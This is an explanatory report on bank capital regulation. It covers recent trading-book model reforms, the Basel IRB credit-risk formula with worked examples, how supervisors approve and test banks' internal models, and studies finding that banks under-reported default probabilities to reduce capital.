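American regulators proposed softer tests in March 2026. *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains that the standardised approach would be the default and that each desk would need approval to use a model. A desk that failed its backtest would immediately lose permission to use its model, but for the first three years a poor attribution result would have no automatic consequence. The proposal would raise capital requirements for trading-related business by an expected 9.2%, although the largest banks' total requirements would fall.

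The EU's delegated regulation, which the Commission adopted on 4 June 2026, would go further from January 2027 until the end of 2029. Banks would run the attribution test only for monitoring. A risk factor could enter the ES model with as few as two real prices in a year, but with fewer prices, the bank would have to assume that selling or hedging the position takes longer. To calculate that period in days, the bank would divide 250 by the number of prices and round up to the next period in the rules. For example, five prices give 50 days, which rounds up to 60.

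The regulation also contains a multiplier for any bank whose requirement would rise under the new rules. If the old rules require £200 million and the new ones £250 million, the bank may multiply the new figure by 0.8 and hold £200 million. The bank would recalculate the multiplier every three months. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, the multiplier also offsets any increase from the output floor.

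This relief weakens the case for building a model. If the bank in the example used a model to cut its new requirement from £250 million to £220 million, the multiplier would rise to 0.91 and the bank would still hold £200 million. The model would save capital only if it brought the requirement below the old level. This may help explain why the relief had, by October, done little to encourage European banks to use models, as Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*.

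The European Parliament and the Council could object to the regulation until early September, or until early December if they extended the deadline. On 3 August, Lovegrove, Born and Vester (2026) wrote that it had not yet entered into force. The relief cannot take effect until the EU publishes the regulation in its Official Journal. As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether the EU has done so or whether either institution objected.

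The Commission plans to propose legislation for permanent changes in the first quarter of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA no action letter and technical considerations*. The Commission will probably drop a rebate for banks on the standardised approach, Wilkes (2026) reported on 3 December in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*. Without the rebate, models would become relatively more attractive.

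The PRA will also grant permission desk by desk in Britain, where the new models start a year after the standardised approach. The nine responses to its proposals on models were generally supportive. But risk managers expect reforms based on the American proposal to increase the use of models only slightly, on a limited number of desks, according to Wilkes (2026) in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*.

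## Approving a bank's credit-risk model

Supervisors can test a trading model against about 250 days of results a year. They have much less data for testing a credit model, because few borrowers default in a normal year and a recession severe enough to threaten the bank may not come for decades. Approval therefore matters more for credit models, since a supervisor who approves a bad one may not find out for years.

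### What the bank estimates and what the regulator fixes

In 1998 many large banks asked the Basel Committee to let them use their own credit-risk models to set their minimum capital for loans. The Committee refused because of problems with the data and with validating the models, according to *New Basel Capital Accord* (Tarullo, 2006), a Georgetown University law professor's testimony to the US Senate. The compromise was the IRB approach, in which the bank's estimates go into the Committee's formula.

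The formula needs three main estimates. PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, LGD is the share of the exposure that the bank would lose in a default, and EAD is the amount the borrower would owe at default. EAD can exceed today's balance because a company in trouble often draws on its credit line before it fails.

Basel II offered two versions for loans to companies, banks and governments. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only PD. The Basel Committee set LGD at 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan and 75% for a subordinated one, which the borrower repays only after its other debts. In the advanced version, the bank estimates PD, LGD and EAD, and calculates the loan's maturity. Retail lending, to individuals and small businesses, has no foundation version, so a bank that models it must estimate all three.

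The advanced version gives a bank more ways to reduce its capital requirement. The requirement is proportional to LGD, so lowering the LGD estimate from 45% to 30% cuts it by a third. The current standard, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, no longer allows the advanced version for loans to banks and other financial firms, or to companies in groups with annual revenue above €500 million.

### The risk-weight formula

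For a loan to a large company that is not in default, the 2004 formula is:

w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w)

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

Risk weight = 12.5 × K

K is the capital needed per £1 of exposure, R the correlation, M the maturity in years and b the strength of the maturity adjustment. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below a given value. G is its inverse. The factor 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%, the minimum capital ratio.

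The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes the model behind this. A company defaults if the value of its assets falls below a threshold, which is given by G(PD). Asset values depend partly on events specific to each company and partly on a single common factor, roughly the state of the economy. In a portfolio of very many small loans, the company-specific effects cancel out and only the common factor matters.

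The formula then sets the common factor at a level so bad that it should occur once in 1,000 years (the 99.9% confidence level). The Committee chose such a high confidence level partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. But this margin is general, and a bank that halves its PD still gets a lower requirement.

The correlation R determines how strongly a bad economy raises defaults. It falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest, because a weak company is more likely to fail for reasons of its own. The correlation is up to four percentage points lower for smaller companies. For retail loans, the Committee derived the correlations partly from the capital figures that large banks' own models produced, so the banks' modelling also influenced the part of the calculation that regulators set.

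The maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans because the borrower's credit quality has more time to deteriorate. With a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, the risk weight is 73% for a one-year loan, 92% at 2.5 years and 124% at five years.

A practical advantage of a model with one common factor is that the capital for a loan depends only on that loan, whatever else the bank owns. But this also means a bank lending only to property developers needs no more capital than one with equally risky borrowers in 50 industries. The Committee calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and left supervisors to deal with less diversified banks individually.

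### What a lower PD saves

For example, a bank lends £100 for 2.5 years with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%. In the one-in-1,000 year, 14.0% of such borrowers default, and the bank loses 45% of what they owe, or £6.31 per £100 lent. The formula subtracts the £0.45 the bank should expect to lose in an average year, because provisions and interest income should cover that. The maturity adjustment multiplies the remaining £5.86 by 1.26, which gives £7.39 of capital and a risk weight of 92.3%.

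| PD | Defaults in the one-in-1,000 year | Risk weight | Capital per £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 29.7% | £2.37 |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 69.6% | £5.57 |
| 1% | 14.0% | 92.3% | £7.39 |
| 2% | 19.0% | 114.9% | £9.19 |

If the bank estimates the PD at 0.5% instead of 1%, its capital requirement falls by £1.82 per £100 of lending, about a quarter. On £10 billion of loans, that is £182 million. The Committee planned to multiply credit RWA under the IRB approach by a scaling factor, then estimated at 1.06, to keep the total capital in the banking system roughly unchanged. That would raise every requirement in the table by 6% but leave the percentage saving the same.

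### Ratings, data and long-run default rates

Suppose a bank applies to use its own model for loans to mid-sized companies and reports an average probability of default (PD) of 0.5%. The supervisor starts with the design of the rating system. Basel II requires separate assessments of the borrower and the loan, and at least seven grades for borrowers that have not defaulted. The written criteria must be clear enough for an outsider to reproduce a rating. Someone who does not benefit from the loan must assign or approve the rating, and the bank must renew it at least once a year.

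A supervisor may find several signs of poor design. Half the borrowers may be in one grade that mixes strong companies with weak ones. When the supervisor re-rates a sample of files, the grades may differ from the bank's. Staff who override the model may nearly always improve the rating. A bank with more than one rating system may be assigning each borrower to whichever system produces the lowest capital requirement, which the rules forbid.

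The bank also needs at least five years of data to estimate PD, and at least seven to make its own LGD and EAD estimates for companies. It must use any longer relevant history it has. It may draw on data from other banks or a rating agency, but must show that the borrowers and lending standards are comparable with its own.

The supervisor also checks what the bank counted as a default. Under Basel II, a borrower defaults when it is more than 90 days late on a material payment or when the bank thinks it unlikely to pay in full. A bank that counted only bankruptcies would miss companies whose debts it had partly forgiven to keep them in business, and its PD estimates would be too low.

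A bank can have the required five years of data and still underestimate the probability of default (PD). Basel II requires the PD for each grade to be a long-run average of yearly default rates. In the example, 0.5% of borrowers defaulted in each of the five years, but none of those years was a recession. If 3% default in a recession year and one year in five is a recession, the long-run average is 1%. Using 1% instead of 0.5% raises the bank's required capital from £5.57 to £7.39 per £100 of exposure.

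Supervisors have to check which years the data cover as well as how many. In a poorly calibrated model, the estimated probabilities of default tend to fall during each boom, and actual defaults then exceed the estimates for several years in a row. When that happens, the bank must raise its estimates.

LGD has a similar problem, because recoveries are often worse when many borrowers fail together. Suppose a bank makes loans of equal size. Ten borrowers default in a good year and it loses 20% of their debts, then 90 default in a recession and it loses 50%. The average of the two yearly rates is 35%, but the average across all 100 defaults is 47%. Basel II requires the bank to use at least the average across all defaults, and a higher figure if losses in a downturn would exceed it. A bank that used 35% would need about a quarter less capital than one that used 47%.

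### Margins and validation

Even a well-calibrated estimate is uncertain, so the bank must add a margin of conservatism. If it raises the PD in the example from 1% to 1.2%, the risk weight becomes 98.3% and the capital becomes £7.87 per £100. The margin should be larger where the data or methods are weaker, but the Committee gave no formula for it. A bank that adds the same small margin to a portfolio with 3,000 past defaults and to one with three has clearly not followed the rule. In less extreme cases, the supervisor and the bank can reasonably disagree about how large the margin should be.

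The bank must also check its own work. A credit risk control unit, independent of the staff who make the loans, is responsible for the rating system, and internal audit or an equally independent team reviews it at least once a year. At least as often, the bank compares actual default rates with the probability of default it estimated for each grade. It must decide in advance how large a gap would call the estimates into question, allowing for the business cycle.

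Supervisors look for evidence that the bank acts on what these checks find. If validators report the same defect three years in a row and nobody fixes it, or if the bank widens its tolerance after a bad result, the validation is not working. The same requirements apply to a model bought from a vendor. If the vendor refuses to explain the method because it is proprietary, the bank cannot meet the documentation requirements.

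### The use test

The use test is meant to stop a bank from using careful estimates for its own decisions while reporting more flattering ones to its supervisor. Ratings and loss estimates must play an essential role in approving credit, managing risk, allocating capital internally and governing the bank. The bank must also show that it has used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years before approval.

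The use test is based on the idea that a bank will take more care over numbers that affect its profits, since a PD that is too low makes it undercharge borrowers. The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) tells supervisors to check whether the bank uses its estimates in planning, managing credit exposures and internal reporting. Warning signs include a bank using poorer data for its regulatory figures than for its own, and a rating system that produces artificially low capital requirements inconsistent with how the bank measures risk internally.

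Under the test, the estimates a bank uses in its business can differ from those it uses to calculate capital, provided it documents and justifies the differences. To price a ten-year loan, for example, a bank needs default probabilities for all ten years, while the capital formula needs one only for the next year. An early draft of the test was detailed and prescriptive, but the final version left much more to supervisors' judgement. A shortfall in one area does not by itself mean failure.

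This flexibility is hard to avoid, but it weakens the test. Tarullo predicted that the largest American banks would keep their own models for business and run the regulatory system alongside them, because the Committee's formula does not reflect each bank's portfolio. The Committee would accept two systems if they shared data and methods and the bank could explain the differences. If the probability of default is 1% in the bank's own system and 0.5% in the regulatory one, the supervisor has to decide whether the figures differ because the systems serve different purposes or because the bank wants to hold less capital.

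### The parallel run and later changes

Before relying on the new figures, the bank calculates its capital requirement under both the old and new rules. Under Basel II, banks adopting the foundation version were to do this for a year. Banks going straight to the advanced version were to spend a year on either parallel calculations or impact studies, then a second year on parallel calculations.

During a parallel run, a supervisor can see whether the bank produces complete figures on time and can explain why they differ from the old ones. Missing loans or an unexplained fall in capital are reasons to delay approval. But the run mainly tests the bank's systems. One or two ordinary years provide little evidence of whether the estimated probabilities of default would be accurate in a recession.

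To keep its approval, the bank must also continue to meet the conditions. It has to record major changes to its rating process so that a supervisor can identify everything altered since the last review. The record matters because ten small changes, each defensible and each lowering required capital by 1%, would together lower it by almost 10%. A supervisor who examined each change separately might object to none of them.

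### Where approval fell short

National supervisors could apply the same agreement differently, so a bank might qualify in one country but not in another. During the first three years, they could let banks start with two years of data for retail estimates and for default probabilities under the foundation approach. They could also relax the requirement that banks had already used their rating systems for three years. For retail loans, they could set the threshold for default as late as 180 days past due, and one country could temporarily do the same for loans to companies.

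The use test gave supervisors even more discretion. Hong Kong's supervisor, the HKMA, let banks extend their use of the ratings gradually (*The Use Test for Internal Ratings-Based Approaches under Basel II*, 2006). It initially required them to use the ratings in at least three areas, including credit approval and credit monitoring. This was a sensible way to introduce a new system and was consistent with the Committee's guidance, but another supervisor could have demanded more.

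Banks could also gain by modelling some portfolios and not others. Suppose a bank has £100 million of loans to unrated companies, with a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 45%, and £100 million of unsecured personal loans, with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 85%. The table uses the 2004 risk weights, before the scaling factor.

| Method | Company loans | Personal loans | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised for both | 100% | 75% | £14.0 million |
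| Model for both | 69.6% | 109.5% | £14.3 million |
| Model for company loans only | 69.6% | 75% | £11.6 million |

Modelling everything would slightly increase this bank's capital requirement, while modelling only the company loans would cut it by 17%. The Committee foresaw this problem and expected a bank that adopted the IRB approach for part of its business to extend it across the whole group, on a timetable agreed with the supervisor and not designed to minimise capital. But it allowed a gradual roll-out and permanent exemptions for immaterial portfolios. A bank could therefore start with the portfolios where it would save most capital, and justify that choice by truthfully saying that they also had the best data.

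The Basel Committee no longer expects a bank to extend the IRB approach across the whole group, only within an asset class, such as companies or residential mortgages. This avoids forcing banks to model portfolios they understand poorly, but it also permanently permits the arrangement in the last row of the table. The trading rules are stricter on paper, because they forbid a bank to exclude a desk in order to save capital.

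Once a supervisor had approved a bank's model, the bank could choose to return to a simpler approach only in extraordinary circumstances, such as selling a large part of its lending business. This restriction was deliberate, because banks could otherwise have switched whenever the model's capital requirement rose.

The supervisor could not easily withdraw approval. A bank that no longer met the conditions could propose a repair plan or argue that the defect was immaterial, and the supervisor would reconsider its eligibility only if it failed at both. In the meantime the supervisor could demand extra capital. Full withdrawal would raise the capital requirement on £10 billion of loans to unrated companies with a PD of 0.5% from £557 million to £800 million. If the defect came to light in a recession, the bank would need the extra £243 million when investors were least willing to provide it.

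### The floors tied to Basel I

Besides relying on approval, the Basel Committee for the first years limited how far a bank's capital requirement could fall below what Basel I would have required.

| Year beginning | Foundation version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2005 | Parallel calculation | Parallel calculation or impact study |
| End of 2006 | 95% | Parallel calculation |
| End of 2007 | 90% | 90% |
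| End of 2008 | 80% | 80% |

Under Basel I, a bank needed £8 million of capital for £100 million of company loans. If its model gives £5.57 million, the 80% floor raises the requirement to £6.4 million, leaving aside adjustments for provisions and deductions. The bank adds 12.5 times the £0.83 million difference to its RWA, which rise from £69.6 million to £80 million. It keeps about two-thirds of the capital saving it would have had without the floor.

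A floor like this works even if the supervisor has misjudged the model, because it does not depend on the bank's estimates. But it restores some of Basel I's crudeness. Once the floor applies, a bank that replaces a loan to a strong company with one to a weak company may see no change in its capital requirement. The Committee said it would keep the floors beyond 2009 if problems emerged, but expected them to become impractical over time because banks would have to keep running the Basel I calculation. It suggested that supervisors could then design floors for individual banks.

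### The American path

The United States took longer to decide. In June 2006, *The Basel Accords* (Eubanks, 2006) reported to Congress that it was still uncertain how American regulators would implement Basel II, while the EU was already implementing it. The regulators' proposal of September 2006 would have required some banks to use the IRB approach and permitted other qualifying banks to use it (Federal Register, 2007). The regulators offered only the advanced version of the approach.

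The proposal had stronger safeguards than the Committee's. As Tarullo described them, the floors in a bank's first three years would be 95%, 90% and 85% of the capital required under the general rules. The agencies would also change the system if total capital at the participating banks fell by more than 10%, which would happen before every bank reached the 85% floor. They would keep the leverage ratio as well.

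Four of the largest American banks had already asked during the summer to use the standardised approach instead, in response to a draft of the proposal that had circulated since the spring. Tarullo inferred that large banks had accepted the advanced version mainly because they expected big reductions in capital, and lost interest when the floors limited those reductions. The cost of the new systems is also enough to explain their request, since a bank would have to pay for them whether or not its capital requirement fell.

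Tarullo supported the four banks' request. He called the advanced version a "monitoring nightmare" because only a team of experts dedicated to one bank could follow what that bank was doing. He thought Congress could hardly judge whether those experts were doing their job, and American regulators would struggle to check their foreign counterparts. He also argued that no formula could settle how much capital banks should have, because that depends on how society weighs the cost of bank failures against the benefits of more lending.

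Some American officials worried that large banks would neglect risk measurement if simpler rules set their capital requirements. Tarullo answered that supervisors could still require good internal models without using them to calculate minimum capital, which would remove the banks' reason to understate risk. The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal to drop the advanced approaches for credit risk would bring American rules close to that position.

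## Checking banks' credit estimates against actual defaults

Once a bank uses an approved credit model, a supervisor or researcher can compare the model's probabilities of default (PDs) with the defaults that follow. This comparison can reveal three problems, each of which takes different data to detect.

Bias means that PDs are too low or too high on average. Finding it requires PDs and later defaults for many borrowers, preferably over good years and bad. Dispersion means that banks give the same borrower different PDs. Measuring it requires estimates from at least two banks for the same borrower on the same date, but no data on defaults. Strategic reporting means that a bank reports lower PDs when it gains from them. Detecting it requires cases in which the gain differs for the same borrower, such as a company with loans from two banks, only one of which uses its own PDs to calculate capital.

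These problems can occur separately. If two banks put a company's PD at 0.5% and 1.5% and the true figure is 1%, they disagree widely but are right on average. If both put it at 0.5%, they agree but are both too low. A bank whose data cover only good years may report PDs that are far too low without intending to save capital.

### How little one portfolio can show

Suppose a bank lends to 400 companies and ten of them default over five years. Over roughly 2,000 company-years, that is a default rate of 0.5% a year. The 95% confidence interval for the annual probability of default runs from 0.24% to 0.92%. If the true probability were 0.24%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of ten or more defaults, and if it were 0.92%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of ten or fewer.

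| Companies | Defaults in five years | Default rate | 95% interval for the PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 400 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.24% to 0.92% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.41% to 0.61% |

For the bank with 400 companies, the 2004 formula (with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years) would require £3.87 of capital per £100 at the lower end of the interval and £7.16 at the upper end. The bank can't tell from its own default record which figure is closer to the truth.

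Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that companies default independently, and in a recession many fail together. With the correlation in the Basel formula, even a very large portfolio with a true PD of 1% would have a default rate below 0.48% in half of all years and above 2.5% in one year out of ten. Since a PD is a long-run average, a bank's estimate of 1% may be right even if 2.5% of its borrowers default in a single year.

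Moderate bias is therefore hard to detect. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.38% for each of 1,000 companies whose true PD is 0.5%. It expects 3.8 defaults a year but will have five on average. If the supervisor investigates whenever there are eight or more, a correct model would trigger an investigation in 4% of years and this one in only 13%, even if defaults are independent. Across 100 such portfolios the error would be obvious, since the PDs would imply 380 defaults and about 500 would occur.

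### German banks, 2008–2012

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) pools loan-level data from Germany in this way. The study, which first circulated as a working paper in 2014, uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the IRB approach, and they accounted for about half of the loans.

The research design relies on how German supervisors introduced the IRB approach. They approved models one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. They couldn't examine every model at once, and they held each one back until they were satisfied with it. For several years, then, the same bank had some corporate portfolios under the IRB approach and others still under the standardised approach, awaiting approval. It reported PDs for both, but only the PDs for approved portfolios affected its capital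 requirement.

The table shows yearly averages from a 2015 version of the study by Behn and colleagues. The default rate is the share of loans that defaulted within the following year.

| Year | Approved: PD | Approved: defaults | Waiting: PD | Waiting: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
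| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

Default rates exceeded the banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) every year in the approved portfolios, but never in the portfolios waiting for approval. The 2015 version of the paper estimates that PDs in the approved portfolios were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. The average estimated shortfall, 0.84 points, is significant only at the 10% level, because defaults cluster by bank and by year and so provide less evidence than the number of loans suggests.

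These averages could mislead if the two groups of portfolios contained different kinds of companies. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two IRB banks at once, with one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in a waiting one. Both banks were estimating the same thing, since a PD describes the company and not the collateral or terms of a particular loan. For the same company in the same year, the PD was 22% to 29% lower in the approved portfolio. The 22% figure adjusts for each bank's general tendency to report high or low PDs in a given year, which the researchers could isolate because each bank had both approved and waiting portfolios.

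At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement per €100 of unsecured lending from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09. For the same company, risk weights, which also reflect collateral, were about 6.5 percentage points lower than the formula would have given with the waiting portfolio's PD.

Actual losses did not justify lower risk weights. The first write-offs in the register were almost the same, at 0.51% of loans in approved portfolios and 0.49% of those in portfolios awaiting approval. After the banks' later corrections, final losses were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher in the approved portfolios. The register lacks loss figures for about a third of the defaulted loans, so the default rates are more reliable evidence.

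Interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the extra risk. The banks charged an average of 8.8% on approved loans and 7.9% on waiting ones. In the 2015 version, the same company paid one to two percentage points more on the approved loan. But the register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, and they had only 1,677 observations for the same-company comparison. A bank may also charge more because a customer has nowhere else to borrow. The interest rates are therefore weaker evidence than the PDs and defaults.

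### Was it the capital requirement?

Banks started with the portfolios for which they had the most data and experience, so the order in which supervisors approved models was not random. The approved models were also better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that wouldn't. That should have made their PDs more accurate, so the order of approval probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

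A more serious objection is that banks may have set PDs too high in the waiting portfolios to impress the supervisor. On average, those PDs were about 0.45 percentage points above the default rate. Behn and colleagues answered in 2015 that a bank had to show that its model predicted defaults neither too high nor too low, so excessive caution would only have delayed approval. They also ran tests within the approved portfolios, where this objection doesn't apply:

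- For the same company in the same year, banks with lower capital ratios reported lower PDs. PDs fell well short of defaults at banks with ratios below 9.9%, while at banks above 16.7% the pattern reversed.
- Loans made in the year after the reform had a larger shortfall than loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans in the waiting portfolios showed no such difference, so a general decline in lending standards before the crisis doesn't explain it.
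- The shortfall was proportionally largest for the safest-looking loans, where cutting the PD by a given amount saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the average PD was 0.06% and 0.53% defaulted.

Honest random errors could explain part of the result for the safest-looking loans, because the loans with the lowest reported PDs would include many that the banks had underestimated by chance. A separate test, which ranked companies by their average PD across banks, is less affected by this problem and gave a result in the same direction.

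It is less clear how the banks arrived at lower PDs. When an existing loan moved into an approved portfolio, its PD didn't change significantly. The problem arose mostly with new loans, perhaps because loan officers left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's management. A supervisor would notice a sudden cut to existing PDs more easily than such an omission.

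Estimates can also be too low without any manipulation. If several banks compete for a customer, the bank whose model gives that customer the lowest PD can offer the best terms and will tend to win the loan. Each model's estimates might be right on average across all applicants and still be too low for the loans the bank makes. This explanation fits the rise in IRB banks' lending after the reform, which was about 9% relative to other banks and was concentrated in companies with low PDs. It fits less well with the higher interest rates. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, and they accept that some of the adjustment may have been unconscious.

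Risk weights tended to be lower and losses higher under the advanced IRB approach, which gives banks more discretion, than under the foundation approach. This is some evidence against another possible cause of the error, that rigid rules made banks keep using approved models they knew were out of date. If that were the cause, banks with more discretion should have done better. However, a full regression estimated the difference too imprecisely to confirm it.

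### What the crisis explains

The German sample begins in 2008, and corporate defaults in Germany peaked in early 2009. A correct long-run PD should be below the default rate in a downturn and above it in a recovery. PDs in the waiting portfolios roughly followed this pattern. In the approved portfolios, PDs stayed below the default rate even after three years of economic recovery, although the gap shrank from 1.5 percentage points in 2008 to 0.5 in 2012.

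The crisis therefore probably explains some of the shortfall. It explains much less of the gap between the two groups, because both went through the same recession. That gap was 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and still 1 point in 2012.

This matters most for the study's largest number. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their PDs, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of their approved loans, an increase of 76%. The calculation treats the default rate of five unusual years as the long-run average, and a longer period with more good years would probably give a smaller figure. The 22% to 29% difference for the same company is a better guide to the effect of the capital rules, since it doesn't depend on how bad those years were.

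### Banks with little capital

American data allow a similar test without a staggered reform. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used reports to regulators on large loans that several banks share. Their sample covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they compared each bank's PD with the median PD among the reporting banks that shared the loan.

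Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default. Across whole portfolios, the difference between a bank with little capital and one with plenty was as large as one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by 33%. These figures are upper limits, and the typical difference would be smaller.

Less cautious banks may both hold less capital and report lower PDs. Plosser and Santos allowed for this by comparing each bank with its own average over time, and still found that banks reported lower PDs when they had less capital. This link was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The PDs of banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in interest rates on their loans, which suggests that those banks used other information to set the rates.

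On average only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, so a bank's own PD has a large influence on the median. The study did not compare PDs with defaults, so it shows that some banks reported lower PDs than others, but not that those PDs were too low. Some of the banks were also still in their parallel run, so a lower PD would have reduced their capital requirement only later.

The two studies also differ on which borrowers give banks the strongest motive to under-report risk. Behn and colleagues expected most under-reporting for safe borrowers, because a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected more for risky borrowers, because a bank needs a larger cut in a high PD to save the same amount. Both teams found the pattern they expected. Since the same formula can support opposite predictions, the pattern across borrowers is weak evidence of motive, and the link with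 bank capital, which both teams found, deserves more weight.

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) examined 115 banks in 21 countries and found that the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell after supervisors approved a bank's IRB models, especially at weakly capitalised banks. Basel II was meant to reward banks for adopting models, and a bank may move into safer lending at the same time, so a fall after approval isn't suspicious in itself. The decline remained after controls for the mix of assets. But bank-wide ratios can't show whether individual PDs were wrong, and Mariathasan and Merrouche described their work on VoxEU as only a first step towards separating accidental from strategic underestimation.

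### Honest disagreement

Banks can disagree about a borrower's risk without any of them trying to reduce their capital requirements. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks' estimates for loans they shared. Their estimates of the probability of default (PD) differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically above or below the median, so for most banks the differences would partly cancel out across a portfolio. Loss given default (LGD) was a bigger problem because many banks' estimates were consistently high or low, which significantly affected their capital requirements and would not show up in a check of PDs alone.

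Behn and colleagues cite the results of *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017) as support for their own. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that lenders' estimates of the same borrower's probability of default differ more when the loan is larger and more banks share it.

Some of this disagreement reflects real knowledge about borrowers. In *Are Banks Really Informed?*, Beyhaghi and Weitzner (2023) found that changes in banks' confidential estimates of expected loss predicted companies' stock returns, bond returns and earnings surprises in the next quarter. The predictive power came from cases where banks had become more pessimistic, mainly about small and fast-growing companies. Banks got some of their information from how companies used their credit lines. A bank that sees a customer suddenly draw £20 million has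 reason to raise that customer's PD before other lenders do, and this information would be lost if all banks had to report the same figure.

This is compatible with the German results, in which approved models separated good borrowers from bad ones better than models still awaiting approval did. A bank can rank its borrowers well and still set every PD a quarter too low. Raw differences in average risk weights are even weaker evidence of bias, because banks lend to different customers. Supervisors try to control for this by having banks run their models on the same portfolio.

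### After 2013

The German data end in 2012 and the American shared-loan data in 2013. Since then, the ECB has taken over supervision of the largest German banks and inspected their models on site. The final Basel III rules also raised the minimum PD and restricted where banks may use their own estimates. None of the studies shows whether a bias of the same size exists today.

Nobody can simply repeat the German test, because it depended on a transition, now over, in which banks had approved portfolios alongside ones awaiting approval. Supervisors can still test the link between a bank's capital and its PDs wherever several banks report on the same borrower, since they hold those reports. According to Behn and colleagues, German supervisors did not have the interest rates on individual loans, which would have let them check whether a bank priced a loan as if it were riskier than its PD implied.

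## Comparing banks' models on the same portfolio

To compare models without the effect of different customers, supervisors give several banks the same exposures and measure how far their models' results differ. This hypothetical portfolio exercise doesn't require waiting for defaults or trading losses, so it can cover borrowers that almost never default.

### How the exercise works

To compare trading models, supervisors write a list of positions, and every bank enters them in its systems on the same day without trading them. Each bank first reports what the positions are worth. If one bank values a position at £2 million and the others at about £1 million, that bank has probably entered it wrongly, and supervisors can ask for a correction before they compare risk figures. The banks then run their models and answer questions about their methods, such as how many years of data they use.

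Because the positions are identical, the spread in the results must come from modelling choices, supervisors' add-ons or mistakes. Supervisors can estimate how much each factor contributes by removing one difference at a time. For example, they can recalculate every bank's capital requirement with the same multiplier and see how far the spread shrinks.

For credit models, supervisors pick borrowers that many banks lend to, such as governments and large companies, and collect each bank's PD and LGD estimates for them. This is harder for mortgages and small businesses, because banks rarely share those customers.

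### The Basel Committee's trading tests

The Basel Committee ran its first exercise in 2012, with 15 international banks and 26 mostly simple portfolios. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the variation on a diversified portfolio to the multipliers that supervisors had set for individual banks. Some of that variation was deliberate, since supervisors raise a multiplier when they distrust a model. But the multipliers were mostly secret, so an investor comparing two banks couldn't allow for them.

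A second exercise followed in June 2013, with 17 banks and more complex positions. Supervisors also visited six of the banks to ask about their models. According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the capital requirement for the broadest portfolio ranged from €6.3 million at one bank to €19.7 million at another.

The table shows the standard deviation of the banks' capital requirements as a percentage of the mean.

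| Diversified portfolio | Actual multipliers | All multipliers set to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 exercise | 31% | 23% |
| 2013, simpler positions | 24% | 26% |
| 2013, all positions | 26% | 30% |

Nearly all the variation in 2013 came from the models. The spread grew slightly when the Committee removed the differences in multipliers, apparently because supervisors had set higher multipliers for some of the banks whose models gave low results.

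The Committee then recalculated each bank's VaR using the same length of data, method of scaling to ten days and way of reading off the percentile. That removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses the banks calculated for the same positions under past market moves.

Banks also disagreed about how much gains on one position would offset losses on another. On the broadest portfolio, this diversification benefit ranged from 60% to 87%, so for every £100 of VaR on the separate positions, one bank would count £40 for the whole portfolio and another only £13. Even so, results varied less for diversified portfolios than for single positions, because a model that produces an unusually high VaR for one position may produce a low one for another.

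### The banking-book study

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks. Average risk weights for credit varied considerably from bank to bank. The Committee attributed most of the variation to differences in the banks' assets, which risk weights are supposed to reflect, but a material part came from the practices of banks and supervisors.

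The Committee examined those practices by collecting 32 international banks' estimates for governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For example, one bank's estimated probabilities of default might all be twice another's.

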